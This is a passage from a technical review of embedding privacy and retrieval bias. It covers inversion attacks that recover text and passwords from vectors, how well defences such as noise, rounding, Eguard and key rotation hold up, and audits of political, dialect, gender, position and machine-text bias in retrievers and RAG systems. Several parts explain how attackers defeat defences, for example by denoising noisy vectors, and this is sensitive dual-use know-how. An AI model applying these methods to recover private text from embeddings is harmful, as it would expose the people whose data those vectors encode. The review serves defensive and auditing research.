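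Each attack was trained once, and the results have no confidence intervals, so small differences between encoders may be noise. The texts were all in English. Vec2text was the only attack method used, so another method might rank the encoders differently.

The study also has no baseline without the embedding, so it does not show how much the attack's language model can guess unaided. This is a bigger problem for BERTScore than for exact match. A model with no information about the target might produce a plausible health question that resembles many others, but it could hardly match 47% of 800 prompts word for word unless the sample contained many duplicates.

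### Text length and passwords

Reconstruction recovered 92% of passages from GTR-base embeddings in a 2023 test, but only 9% of Wikipedia passages in a 2026 test. The 2026 test used five rounds of correction instead of 50 and one candidate instead of several, which probably explains part of the difference. Text length may explain some of the rest.

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran vec2text with the published models. They confirmed the main result, recovering 94% of the 32-token passages exactly. For ada-002, the only published model was trained on texts of up to 128 tokens. It recovered 4.8% of 32-token texts exactly, compared with the 61% that Morris and colleagues reported for a model trained on texts of that length. Each attack worked best on texts of the length it was trained for. Elaasar and Lopes also trained on passages of up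 to 128 tokens, then tested on single short sentences. An attacker who trained on short sentences and ran a longer search would probably recover more than their table shows.

The reproduction was less successful on unfamiliar kinds of text. On a biomedical collection, BLEU was 8.6, compared with 22.8 in the original paper. Seputis and colleagues suspect that Morris and colleagues used unreleased model versions. They also note that some of the original samples had as few as 90 texts.

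They also embedded passwords from a real leak, 1,000 at each of three strengths. Vec2text recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones from the ada-002 vectors, though it was not trained on passwords. It recovered none from the GTR-base vectors. Passwords carry little meaning, so the ada-002 vectors evidently preserve some spelling as well as meaning.

### Why a failed reconstruction proves little

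A successful reconstruction sets a minimum on what a vector contains. If the attacker's result x̂ depends on the text x only through the vector e, then

I(x; x̂) ≤ I(x; e)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Decoding can't add information about the text that the vector lacks. A language model can still guess common phrases correctly by luck, which is why baselines without the embedding matter.

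The inequality sets no maximum. Before vec2text, a leading attack used the language model GPT-2 to generate the text in a single pass. On the GTR-base passages, it recovered no passage exactly and had a BLEU score of 1.0 out of 100. Vec2text later recovered 92% of similar passages exactly from the same encoder's embeddings. An auditor who relied on the older attack would have declared the vectors safe, and vec2text would have disproved that within months.

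*Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) describes a system that pools the vectors of every four tokens and adds noise. Up to ten rounds of guided search recovered little meaningful wording, and the paper concludes that pooling gives qualitatively stronger protection than a single vector. That may be right, but an attack trained on pooled vectors could recover more text than a general search.

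Serious leaks can also occur when reconstruction scores are low. Vec2text's reconstruction of one clinical note was nearly gibberish and misspelt the surname "Arntson" as "Arpson", but it still showed that an infant remained on a breathing tube. Even when a reconstruction misses a diagnosis completely, a probe might detect it in the vector.

Most of these tests used texts of 128 tokens or fewer, while many encoders accept thousands. Longer texts are harder to recover word for word, but they aren't necessarily safe. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of ZSinvert, token F1 stayed around 50 as text length increased from 16 to 128 tokens.

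### What defences cost and how well they hold up

*TextCrafter* (2025) says a defence must make reconstruction worse while leaving search or classification as good as before. The simplest attempt is to add Gaussian noise to each coordinate of a vector. On GTR-base, Morris and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 cut reconstruction BLEU from 80 to 10 and lowered retrieval quality (NDCG@10) only from 0.302 to 0.296, but that ten times as much noise destroyed retrieval.

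That favorable result came from a test in which the attacker had trained on clean vectors and made no allowance for noise. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who did allow for it. The paper assumed that every vector the attacker obtains is noisy, including those for the attacker's own guesses. Vec2text then compares two noisy vectors, and their difference contains noise from both. For a vector of 768 numbers and σ = 0.01, the noise has a length of about 0.28 in one vector and about 0.39 in the difference. As the guess improves, the noise swamps the signal that should guide the next correction.

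Their attack first trains a small network to remove the noise. Normally that would require clean vectors z to learn from, but a result from statistics, Stein's unbiased risk estimate, makes them unnecessary:

E‖h(y) − z‖² = E[‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y)] − dσ²

y is the noisy vector, h is the denoising network, d is the number of coordinates, and div h measures how strongly the network's output responds to small changes in its input. The right-hand side doesn't contain z, so the attacker can minimise it using noisy vectors alone. They can estimate σ by embedding the same text about ten times and measuring how much the results vary.

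On noisy GTR-base vectors, the adapted attack reached a BLEU of 49, compared with 13 for the unadapted attack and 63 on clean vectors. This was 78% of the clean score, and the equivalent figure on a second encoder, GTE-base, was 72%. When σ was doubled, to a noise level not used in training, the adapted attack still reached a BLEU of 40.

ZSinvert may work on noisy embeddings without being adapted, but the evidence conflicts. Zhang and colleagues originally found a token F1 of about 54 on GTR-base, both with this much noise and without it. When Wang and colleagues ran ZSinvert on noisy GTR-base vectors, they got a token F1 of 15 and a BLEU of about 1. Neither paper explains the gap.

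Rounding is another option that takes little computation. Seputis and colleagues stored each coordinate as an 8-bit number, which can take only 256 values. On five collections, vec2text's BLEU scores fell from 36–63 to 16–27, while retrieval hardly changed. Unlike noise, rounding has no strength setting to tune. But the attack was again not adapted to the defense, and Seputis and colleagues warn that an attacker could train on rounded vectors.

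*Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents Eguard, which uses a trained network to convert each vector into a safer one. The network is trained to weaken the link between vector and text while keeping the vector useful for chosen tasks. Across four encoders, the token F1 of reconstructed text fell from 82–99 to 3–6, while accuracy on sentiment, inference and question retrieval stayed within about 2.3 percentage points of the original. Training took 1.6 to 3.4 times as long per batch as usual, a one-off increase.

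These are the best results of any defence here, but they were measured against a single-pass GPT-2 decoder, without vec2text's correction loop. Liu and colleagues report that Eguard also withstood an attacker who trained on protected vectors. Protection and accuracy both dropped when they applied Eguard to an encoder it hadn't been trained on, so an operator who changes encoder would have to retrain it.

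| Defence | Attack | Reconstruction, before → after | Usefulness, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, σ = 0.01 (GTR-base) | vec2text, unadapted | BLEU 80 → 10 | NDCG@10 0.302 → 0.296 |
| Noise, σ = 0.01 (GTR-base) | vec2text with denoising | BLEU 63 → 49 | Not measured in this test |
| 8-bit rounding (GTR-base, one collection) | vec2text, unadapted | BLEU 59 → 19 | NDCG@10 0.281 → 0.281 |
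| Eguard (T5, film reviews) | GPT-2 decoder | Token F1 94 → 5 | Accuracy 94.3% → 93.8% |

Differential privacy adds noise calibrated to formally guarantee that the output reveals only a limited amount about the input. When Chen and colleagues tested it against ALGEN, ROUGE-L was between 11 and 13 for every encoder, about the same as for random vectors. This result contradicts their conclusion that no defence they tried stops the attack. They report that at the weakest privacy setting, the vectors were almost as useful for classification as before. Liu and colleagues found a much greater loss of usefulness with a similar method, which reduced accuracy on film reviews from 94% to 55%, close to guessing between two classes. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) attributes such losses to spreading noise over every coordinate, and proposes concentrating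 it on the ones that reveal a chosen sensitive concept.

Some operators might prefer to scramble the vectors with a secret key, since this can leave search results unchanged. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that multiplying every vector by a secret number achieves nothing, because an attacker can rescale the vectors to length 1. A secret rotation is stronger because vec2text can't read the rotated vectors directly, and it keeps the ranking the same because it preserves the angles between vectors. In a test on 500 vectors in *Ghost Vectors* (2026), rotation cut ROUGE-L from 21 to 7, and undoing it brought the score back to 21. The server has to keep the key to use it, so a thief who copies the server's configuration along with the database gets the key as well as the vectors.

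Users had supposedly deleted those 500 vectors. Vector databases often perform a "soft" delete, which marks a vector as deleted but leaves it in storage, where an intruder can still invert it. The remedy in *Ghost Vectors* is to encrypt stored vectors and regularly replace the key, destroying the old one so that nobody can decrypt what was deleted.

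## Whether an encoded attribute changes what people are shown

A trait that a probe can predict from a vector may not affect the ranking, because the ranking depends on how that vector compares with the vectors of particular items.

For a query or user vector e, item d₁ ranks above item d₂ when e · (d₁ − d₂) is positive. Suppose a trait moves e by an amount δ in the direction v. The gap between the two scores then changes by

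δ v · (d₁ − d₂)

The order of the two items flips only if this change is larger than the original gap between them. It won't be if the items barely differ along v, or if one is far more relevant than the other. Even when the order does flip, a swap between ranks 300 and 301 doesn't change what a person is shown if they see only the top ten results.

In the two-coordinate example, document C outranked the more relevant document B because the patient's query had a dialect coordinate of 0.28. If the coordinate were 0.1 for one dialect and −0.1 for the other, a probe could still separate the dialects perfectly, but B would rank above C for both patients. The order of A and B would still differ between the patients, so the same trait can affect the order of some pairs of documents and not others.

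### Comparing the lists that groups receive

One way to check for an effect is to run the attribute test on the recommendations instead of the vectors. In *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026) ran both tests and compared the results. They used MovieLens-1M, treated gender and age as binary attributes, and kept the test users out of the recommenders' training data. Their basic recommender compresses a user's list of liked films into a vector and predicts further films from it. They also tested versions meant to hide the attributes, either by adding and removing films in the user's history or by filtering the vector.

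For "representation AUC", a logistic regression predicted the trait from the user's vector. For "recommendation AUC", the prediction could use only the 40 films recommended to that user, and the team made it in two ways. One was a neural network that read the list. The other gave each film a demographic ratio,

(interactions with the film by the smaller group) / (all interactions with the film)

and used the median ratio in the list as the score.

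On MovieLens, the AUC for predicting gender and age was still around 0.6 from the vectors but approached 0.5, or chance, from the top 40 recommendations. Removing the rest of the signal from the vectors might have reduced recommendation accuracy without making the lists any more alike.

Representation AUC was also a poor guide to which method worked best, because methods with the same representation AUC produced lists that revealed the trait to different degrees. The team also generated synthetic data, typically with 4,000 users and 4,000 items, and controlled how much the two groups' tastes overlapped. When tastes were fairly similar, the history-editing method matched the filtering method on recommendation AUC even though its representation AUC was about 0.04 higher. On MovieLens, the filtering method had the advantage instead. An operator who chose between the methods by probing vectors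 could therefore pick the one whose recommendations differ more between the groups.

A recommendation AUC of 0.5 should be interpreted as cautiously as a failed probe. In toy tests by Vassøy and colleagues, the neural classifier routinely failed to beat 0.5 once they added a little noise, even though a simple average would have scored about 0.6. They accept that a better classifier might find more in the recommendation lists.

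They also describe representation AUC as an upper bound on recommendation AUC, but one of their baselines violates that bound. It recommends the most popular items to everyone and has no user vectors, yet on some synthetic datasets users' groups could be predicted from its recommendations. This happens because the system never recommends an item someone has already chosen. For example, if most women have already seen a popular film, it is recommended mainly to men.

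Another measure compares the rankings of the 40 items recommended most often to each group, with scores from 1 for identical lists to −1 for lists with nothing in common. A recommender that picks items at random scored −1, even though it treats everyone alike. Auditors should therefore run random and popularity baselines before drawing strong conclusions from a difference between groups.

Researchers still use vector tests as a substitute for comparing outputs. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) defines a fair recommender as one whose recommendations would stay the same if the user had any other demographic label. But it measures unfairness by how far a classifier's AUC on the model's representations is from 0.5. A high score shows that a trait is available to the recommender, but doesn't show whether the recommendations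 would change if the trait did, as the definition requires.

### Changing one thing at a time

Comparing the recommendations that existing men and women receive shows only an association, because the groups may differ in many other ways. Sharma and colleagues describe how to run causal tests of recommenders. The auditor specifies an intervention, an outcome, and a metric that turns the outcome into a number. The intervention might change a user's own ratings, other users' data or the recommendations themselves. A counterfactual metric measures what a particular user would have received if they had behaved differently in the past, given everything else that happened, but auditors can rarely get the data for that.

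An existing metric of this kind, stochastic reachability, measures how much power users have over their own recommendations. For user i and item j at time t, it is

max over f of E[ P(Aᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = j | do(Oᵢ,ₜ = f(Aᵢ,ₜ))) ]

where A is what the system recommends, O is the user's ratings, and f is a rule for rating whatever appears. The "do" means that the auditor sets the ratings instead of observing them. The result is the highest chance of seeing item j next that the user can bring about by rating strategically. Sharma and colleagues extended the metric to several rounds of recommendations. They found that matrix factorisation gave users more power to reach new items than a recurrent neural network did, but also left them more exposed to strangers' ratings.

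The recipe also works for sensitive traits. An auditor can't assign someone a new gender or dialect, but can change the signals that reach the system. For a search engine, the auditor writes pairs of queries for the same thing that differ only in the signal, runs them, and averages the differences in outcome across pairs. To check whether that average could be due to chance, the auditor can randomly flip the sign of each difference, recompute the average, and repeat this many times to see how often the result is at least as large as the original.

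### Political lean and dialect in search queries

Tang and colleagues ran the most thorough paired test so far, on five dense retrievers and BM25, an older ranking formula that matches words and uses no embeddings.

For politics, they searched about 17,000 news articles that the media-rating site AllSides had grouped by story and labelled left, centre or right. They kept only stories with equal numbers of left and right articles, so that the corpus wouldn't favour either side. A language model then wrote pairs of queries, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, about 1,000 of the stories. Both queries in a pair had to share a frame, such as economics or fairness, because the two sides might otherwise ask about different aspects of the story. This produced 3,723 pairs.

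The lean of a result list is

lean(q) = (right articles − left articles) / k

with k = 10. The gap is the lean for the right-leaning query minus the lean for the left-leaning one, so a positive gap means that people tend to get articles from their own side. The team counted only pairs in which both queries found another article about the same story.

For natural queries, the researchers used the titles of posts from two Reddit forums, r/AskALiberal and r/AskConservatives. Two language models classified each poster's politics from the body of the post, without the title, and the researchers kept only posts on which the models agreed. That left 1,327 liberal and 1,225 conservative queries. For these queries, they measured political lean only over articles that two language models both rated relevant.

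The health test used 112,165 replies from doctors on an online advice service. The team rewrote each of 4,999 questions in White Mainstream English in three versions with features of African American Language. They measured the reciprocal rank of the doctor's original reply. They also compared 647 real questions that a classifier had linked to African American Language with 659 real ones in White Mainstream English.

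| Retriever | Lean gap, paired | Lean gap, Reddit | Dialect gap, paired | Dialect gap, real questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.027 | 0.109 | 0.050 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.069 | 0.023 | 0.077 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.025 | 0.186 | 0.051 | 0.091 |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.023 | 0.103 | 0.027 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.045 | 0.136 | 0.040 | 0.064 |
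| BM25 | 0.043 | 0.195 | 0.024 | 0.040 |

Every gap is positive, and all but one are statistically significant. The exception is BGE-large on the real health questions.

The paired political gaps are small. Replacing one left article with one right article in a list of ten changes the lean by 0.2, so an average gap of 0.023 equals a net of one such replacement in about every nine pairs. The Reddit gaps look much larger partly because lean was averaged over only the few relevant articles in each list. Without that filter, the gaps were 0.020 to 0.056 for the dense retrievers and 0.009 for BM25.

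The dialect result is harder to interpret. The rewriting software made mistakes unrelated to African American Language, such as changing "I" to "she" halfway through a question and garbling ordinary words. Tang and colleagues say these errors probably inflate the paired gap. The real questions avoid the problem, but they come from different patients with different complaints.

A further experiment avoids both difficulties. The team had a language model translate the 647 real questions into White Mainstream English and searched again. Mean reciprocal rank rose by 0.032 for BGE-large, 0.044 for Llama-Nemotron and 0.023 for BM25. For the other three retrievers, it changed by 0.005 or less, although their gaps on the real questions were 0.062 to 0.077. Tang and colleagues read this as a sign that translation is a weak remedy. The result also suggests that, for these three retrievers, most of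 the gap comes from what the patients asked about rather than their dialect. The translations may have lost or added medical details, so this isn't conclusive.

### Vocabulary or something deeper

A retriever might favour articles from the user's own side simply because the two sides use different words. To check, Tang and colleagues scored every word by how strongly it was associated with one group's queries, and added up the scores of the words in each query. For the paired data, they then fitted

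Δ = α + β(lex₁ − lex₂) + ε

where Δ is the gap for a pair, lex₁ and lex₂ are the word scores of its two queries, and α is the gap that would remain if the scores were equal.

The control hardly changed the paired gaps. For the dense retrievers, the remaining political gaps were 0.018 to 0.031 and the dialect gaps 0.021 to 0.047, all significant. The control had a larger effect on Reddit, where the gaps for BGE-large and Qwen3 were no longer significant and those for Llama-Nemotron, Octen and OpenAI shrank but remained. It didn't work properly on the real health questions, because the words most typical of one group included "periods" and "baby", which reflect the patients' complaints more than their dialect.

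BM25 responds only to words, so its whole gap must come from vocabulary. Yet after the control, 0.038 of its 0.043 political gap and all of its dialect gap remained. The control's single total per query evidently misses much of what matters about word choice, such as which words also appear in the articles. Vocabulary may therefore explain more of the dense retrievers' remaining gaps than it appears to.

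Tang and colleagues also trained linear probes on the query embeddings of the four open-weight retrievers. The probes scored an F1 of about 85% for political lean and 99% for dialect, and at most layers they detected information beyond the individual words. The dialect score may partly reflect the rewriting software's mistakes.

These scores are a poor guide to the size of the effect on results. Dialect was almost perfectly readable, but the paired dialect gap was more than twice as large for Llama-Nemotron as for Qwen3. Lean was readable most of the time, yet the average gap for these four retrievers amounted to a net change of only one replaced article in every seven to nine pairs. Tang and colleagues call the probe result a prerequisite for a gap beyond vocabulary, not proof of one.

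### Finding the cause inside the model

Paired queries show that a signal changes the results, but not which part of the encoder is responsible. An auditor with access to the weights can use activation patching to look for that part, by copying internal values from one run of the model into another.

Parry, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MechIR*, provide software for doing this with search models. It needs two inputs that differ in one respect, padded to the same length, and runs the model three times:

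1. It runs the model on one input and saves the internal values.
2. It does the same with the other input.
3. It reruns the input with the lower expected relevance score, replacing the values of one component with those saved from the other run.

If the replacement raises the score most of the way to that of the other input, the component accounts for much of the difference. Repeating the third run for each component shows where the model processes the signal. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025) explains that researchers prefer this to probing individual components because a probe can show that a component's values correlate with a concept, but not that the component affects the output.

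Parry and colleagues demonstrated the method by adding query words to about 1,000 documents. In a reranker, which reads the query and document together, several attention heads (the components that pass information between words) responded consistently. In a dense retriever, which embeds the query and document separately, the effect was spread over many heads, and none stood out. If sensitive traits behave the same way, auditors may be unable to trace their effect in a dense retriever to a single component that engineers could fix.

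*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) applies patching to gender. For example, it pairs the query "career opportunities nurse" with two versions of a document about nursing careers, one addressed to women and one to men. It also uses path patching, which traces the signal's route by changing only what one component passes to another. A head counts as part of the route if its effect is at least two standard deviations from the average across heads. Because this threshold is relative, it can select heads even when every effect is tiny, so an auditor should also report the size of the effect on the relevance score.

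Researchers can also edit the finished vector. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, enlarged the part of each query vector that lay along the embedding of the word "female". The retriever then returned more documents about women, so this direction does affect the ranking. But at the settings they needed to balance the system's answers, retrieval quality on standard benchmarks fell from 0.526 to 0.419 or lower, so the change evidently affected more than gender.

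### From retrieved documents to generated answers

In retrieval-augmented generation, people may see only an answer based on the ranking. Kim and colleagues measured how much of an encoder's bias carries over into that answer.

They asked 145 questions that either a man or a woman could answer, such as naming a famous athlete, and 200 political questions with a liberal and a conservative option. Their bias score is the share of outputs favouring women or conservative views minus the share favouring men or liberal views, so it runs from −1 to 1. They applied it to the top retrieved document (E), to the language model answering alone (L) and to the complete system (R), and proposed that

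R = s·E + L + ε

where s is the language model's sensitivity to the document and ε covers everything else. To test this, they fine-tuned 120 encoders to have different biases and connected 40 of them to six language models.

For each language model, the system's bias rose roughly linearly with the encoder's. On gender, all six models favoured men, scoring −0.51 to −0.67 without retrieval and about the same with it. The original encoder, GTE-base, scored −0.25. A neutral encoder would not have balanced the answers. With the three Llama models, the encoder had to favour women by 0.32 to 0.38 to do so. An encoder with 109 million parameters could therefore offset the bias of a language model with 405 billion.

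On politics, where GTE-base scored −0.43, the language models varied more:

| Language model | Alone | With GTE-base | Encoder bias that balances the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 |
| Llama 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 |
| Llama 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 |

The linear relationship is better supported than the explanation for it. A line through the two points for Llama 405B has a slope of about 1 and passes close to the origin, so the system's answers leaned about as far as the document did. But the formula also includes the model's own bias of −0.81, so ε, which Kim and colleagues call a noise term, has to be about 0.77 to cancel it. The prompts may explain much of this, because the political prompt told the model to answer "based on the CONTEXT" only when a document was supplied. The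 experiment therefore shows how bias spreads when a model has been told to rely on what it is given.

The encoder's score also includes the bias of the corpus, since a retriever can only return documents that the corpus contains. The political labels are uncertain too. The language model that assigned them agreed with human judges 60% of the time, although the humans agreed with each other only 64% of the time.

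Kim and colleagues retrieved a single document, while real systems usually retrieve several. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the formula to

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + L + ε

where Eₚ is the average bias of the documents in position p and wₚ is that position's influence. They set the biases directly by choosing which group each document came from, and then tested the formula on combinations they hadn't used to fit it. On politics, with two, three or five documents, it explained 90% to 99% of the variation in the answers' bias for all four language models. On gender it did as well with two documents, but with five it explained only 40% for Gemma.

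Gemma often refused to answer the gender questions, and a refusal counts as zero bias. Without retrieval, it refused 97% of them and scored −0.03, close to zero. With one retrieved document, it refused 15% and scored −0.67. An auditor who reported only the bias score would have missed that the system seemed balanced without retrieval because it rarely answered.

Zhao and colleagues also found that retrieval can reduce or increase a model's bias. Adding one retrieved document reduced Llama's political bias from −0.72 to −0.30, because the retrieved documents were more balanced than the model. Llama was nearly neutral on gender without retrieval, at −0.07, but moved to −0.80 with a retriever that strongly favoured men.

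*Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (Parihar and Cheng, 2026) measured stereotypes rather than which group the answers favoured. Adding five retrieved passages lowered Llama 3 8B's overall bias score from 2.72 to 2.33 with one corpus and 2.31 with another. When the model also reasoned step by step, the scores rose to 3.41 and 3.53, compared with 2.77 for reasoning without retrieval. Parihar and Cheng ran each test once. They also used the same encoder throughout, so the results show the effect of retrieval as a whole, not the encoder's contribution.

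### When matching a user's identity is a fault

Showing different people different results isn't always a problem. Tang and colleagues give the example of sickle cell disease, which is more common in some groups than in others, so a patient's background can make a document more relevant. Whether gender should affect results depends on the subject. In the gender patching study's documents, an article on "triggers of female hair loss" may be more useful to a woman than the male version, but it's hard to see why a search for nursing careers should favour either sex.

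The dialect test is the clearer example of a fault, because the patient wants the same medical answer however the question is phrased, and ranking that answer lower has no benefit. But the metric tracks only the doctor's original reply, and Tang and colleagues didn't check whether another of the 112,165 replies answered the question just as well.

Their political test is more open to dispute because its paired queries can ask for different facts. In one pair about the minimum wage, the left-leaning query asks whether an increase would reduce inequality and poverty, and the right-leaning one asks whether it would unfairly distribute job losses. The two queries share a story and a frame, but an article about job losses answers the second one better. If right-leaning outlets write more of those articles, even a retriever that ranked only by relevance would show a gap. A stricter test would count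 only articles that judges found equally relevant to both queries.

Tang and colleagues worry that results which keep confirming people's views will deepen polarisation. That could happen even if every article answered the question. Their experiment measured only what the retrievers returned, so it doesn't show how the results affected readers.

Vassøy and colleagues suggest that the right standard for recommenders depends on whether the data can be trusted. Career data may reflect past barriers more than what men and women want, which is a reason to recommend similar jobs to both. Where differences in taste are long-standing, it may make more sense to let the lists differ and check that the recommendations are equally good for each group.

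## Documents that retrievers favour or miss for reasons other than relevance

A ranking can also depend on how a document is written. An auditor can test for this by comparing the scores of two documents that answer a query equally well but differ in one property, such as length. Any consistent difference in their scores comes from that property. These preferences arise in ordinary training, but people who plant documents can exploit them.

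Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, built such pairs from Re-DocRED, a dataset of Wikipedia-based texts with labelled facts. They turned each fact into a query, such as "Where was X educated?", and kept the facts where a single sentence names both X and the answer. This let them move that sentence or change the text around it.

For each property, they compared 250 pairs and reported a t-statistic, the average difference in score divided by its standard error. This statistic shows how consistent a preference is, but not how many ranks a document loses.

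### Length

In the length test, one document contained only the answer sentence, and the other added unrelated sentences from the same article after it. The retrievers scored the shorter document higher. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the extra text dilutes the answer because one vector has to summarise everything. Many readers would also prefer the shorter document, so the retrievers' bias does most harm when a short document without the answer outranks a longer one that has it.

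Length affects embeddings even when there is no query. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) took 20,000 comments and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. As the comments got longer, their average similarity to one another under BGE, an open encoder, rose from 0.452 to 0.612. An auditor comparing similarity in two sets of documents should therefore match their lengths first.

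For newer encoders, the best figures come from the benchmark in *PosIR* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A language model wrote queries about documents of up to about 2,048 tokens and marked the passage that answers each one. The benchmark groups queries by document length, then by the passage's position. The table compares the groups with the shortest and longest documents, averaged over ten languages. Position sensitivity runs from 0 to 1, and higher values mean the passage's position matters more.

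| Encoder | NDCG@10, up to 512 tokens | NDCG@10, over 1,536 tokens | Position sensitivity, up to 512 tokens | Position sensitivity, over 1,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| inf-retriever-v1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| KaLM-Embedding-12B | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
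| Average of all ten tested | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

All ten encoders did worse on long documents. KaLM scored highest of the ten on MMTEB, a standard leaderboard, but was second worst on the longest documents. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to training mainly on short inputs.

The long documents come with different queries from the short ones, so this isn't a paired test. Length is also only part of the problem. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) points out that texts of the same length can embed very differently, depending on how their meaning changes from beginning to end. A long document on one subject may be easier to find than an equally long one that covers several.

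### Position of the answer

When Fayyaz and colleagues moved the answer sentence away from the start of a document, every retriever they tested gave the document a lower score on average. The *PosIR* benchmark measures the effect on rankings. It divides documents into 20 equal parts, computes NDCG@10 separately for answers in each part, and defines position sensitivity as

1 − (lowest score / highest score)

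For the longest documents, the worst answer position scored 41% below the best on average. This gap overstates the bias somewhat, because the highest and lowest of 20 noisy scores would differ even for a neutral retriever. Most of the encoders favoured answers near the beginning, but NV-Embed-v2 favoured the end.

*An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) describes earlier work that traced position bias to training and found that MS MARCO made it worse. MS MARCO is a widely used set of search queries with passages that people marked as relevant, and the relevant text is usually near the beginning of the passage.

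In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) tested whether training data causes position bias by training eight models on Wikipedia articles, with queries answerable from only the first, middle or last third of an article. In every model, the bias followed the training data. Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 on early answers after training on first-third queries and 0.415 after training on last-third queries. On late answers, it scored 0.407 and 0.702 respectively.

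Training on an even mix of positions cut position sensitivity by 56% to 87% compared with the worst of the deliberately skewed versions. An operator who retrained an ordinary encoder might see a smaller reduction.

Yu and colleagues also ran a paired test that an auditor could copy. They moved the answer to ten places in a document, left the other text unchanged, and measured the document's cosine similarity with the query each time. For a ModernBERT encoder trained on queries about the first third of documents, similarity differed by 0.0215 between the best and worst places. After balanced training, the difference was 0.0019.

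Standard benchmarks can give higher scores to models that favour text near the start of a document. On three benchmarks, models trained on examples with answers near the start averaged an NDCG@10 of 0.393, compared with 0.345 after balanced training, largely because the evidence in two of the three is mostly near the beginning. An operator who chose an encoder by those averages would pick the more biased one.

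### Exact names and repeated words

A good retriever should match a person's name across different spellings. Fayyaz and colleagues give an example with two documents and a query about when "Seyhun" was born. The document that uses "Seyhun" scores higher than the one that uses "Houshang Seyhoun".

Across 250 such pairs, the t-statistic was 14.4 for Contriever trained on MS MARCO and 16.6 for Dragon+, another dense retriever. Dividing these by √250 gives average differences of 0.9 and 1.05 standard deviations, which are large. People whose names have several common spellings may therefore be harder to find. Extra sentences that repeated the name also raised a document's score, even though they didn't help answer the question.

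A final test combined several of these preferences. One document gave the name of the person or thing twice, followed by a related sentence that didn't contain the answer. The other had the answer sentence in the middle of eight sentences from an unrelated document. Eight retrievers preferred the document with the answer in only 0.4% to 8.0% of pairs.

Few real documents look like either of these, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary searches fail. It does show that a retriever can weight a name more heavily than an answer. Most of the models in these tests date from 2021 to 2023, but ReasonIR-8B, from 2025, reached only 8.0%.

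### Text written by language models

To test whether retrievers rank human or machine writing higher, researchers have a language model rewrite human passages without changing their meaning. They then put both versions in one corpus and compare their rankings.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 13 retrievers and 14 datasets in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*. Their score is the share of the top five results written by humans minus the share written by machines, with higher positions weighted more. It ranges from −1 when all five are machine-written to 1 when all five are human-written.

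The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written text in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset, with scores from −0.01 to −0.34. The rewritten passages were often shorter, but the preference remained after the team lengthened them.

General-purpose encoders were less consistent. GTE favoured machine-written text on 13 of the 14 datasets, whereas BCE favoured human text on 12. None of the 13 retrievers was a newer encoder built on a large language model, so these figures don't show which kind of text such an encoder would favour, if either.

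Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, dispute the earlier view that dense retrievers are inherently biased towards machine-written text. They compared retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO. On a dataset of scientific claims, before this training, Contriever ranked the human version of a correct passage first for 27.7% of queries and the machine version first for 22.7%. Afterwards, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. The preference also reversed on a second dataset. Huang and colleagues found similar shifts in three retrievers, so there is fairly strong evidence that this training pushes rankings towards machine-written text.

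It is less clear why retrievers favour machine-written text. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) argues that they overrate text with low perplexity, which a language model can easily predict. Machine-written passages usually have lower perplexity than human ones, and passages marked relevant in MS MARCO also tend to have low perplexity. A retriever could therefore learn to use predictability as a proxy for relevance.

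But when Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity using the retrievers' own encoders, it agreed with relevance about as often as expected by chance. Huang and colleagues found correlations of just −0.02 to −0.03 between perplexity and score across 57.6 million query-document pairs. These correlations don't rule out perplexity as an explanation, because most of those documents differ in topic, and those differences could hide an effect that matters between two versions of the same passage.

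The preference has a partly consistent direction in the embeddings. Huang and colleagues averaged the difference between machine and human versions and removed that direction from every passage vector. Across five datasets, 10% to 67% of the average preference remained, depending on the retriever. Keyword search doesn't consistently favour either kind of text, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

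### Predicting which entities a retriever will miss

Paired tests require an auditor to suspect a particular property in advance. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, instead looked for "blind spots", their term for people, places and other named entities that retrievers often miss, whatever the reason.

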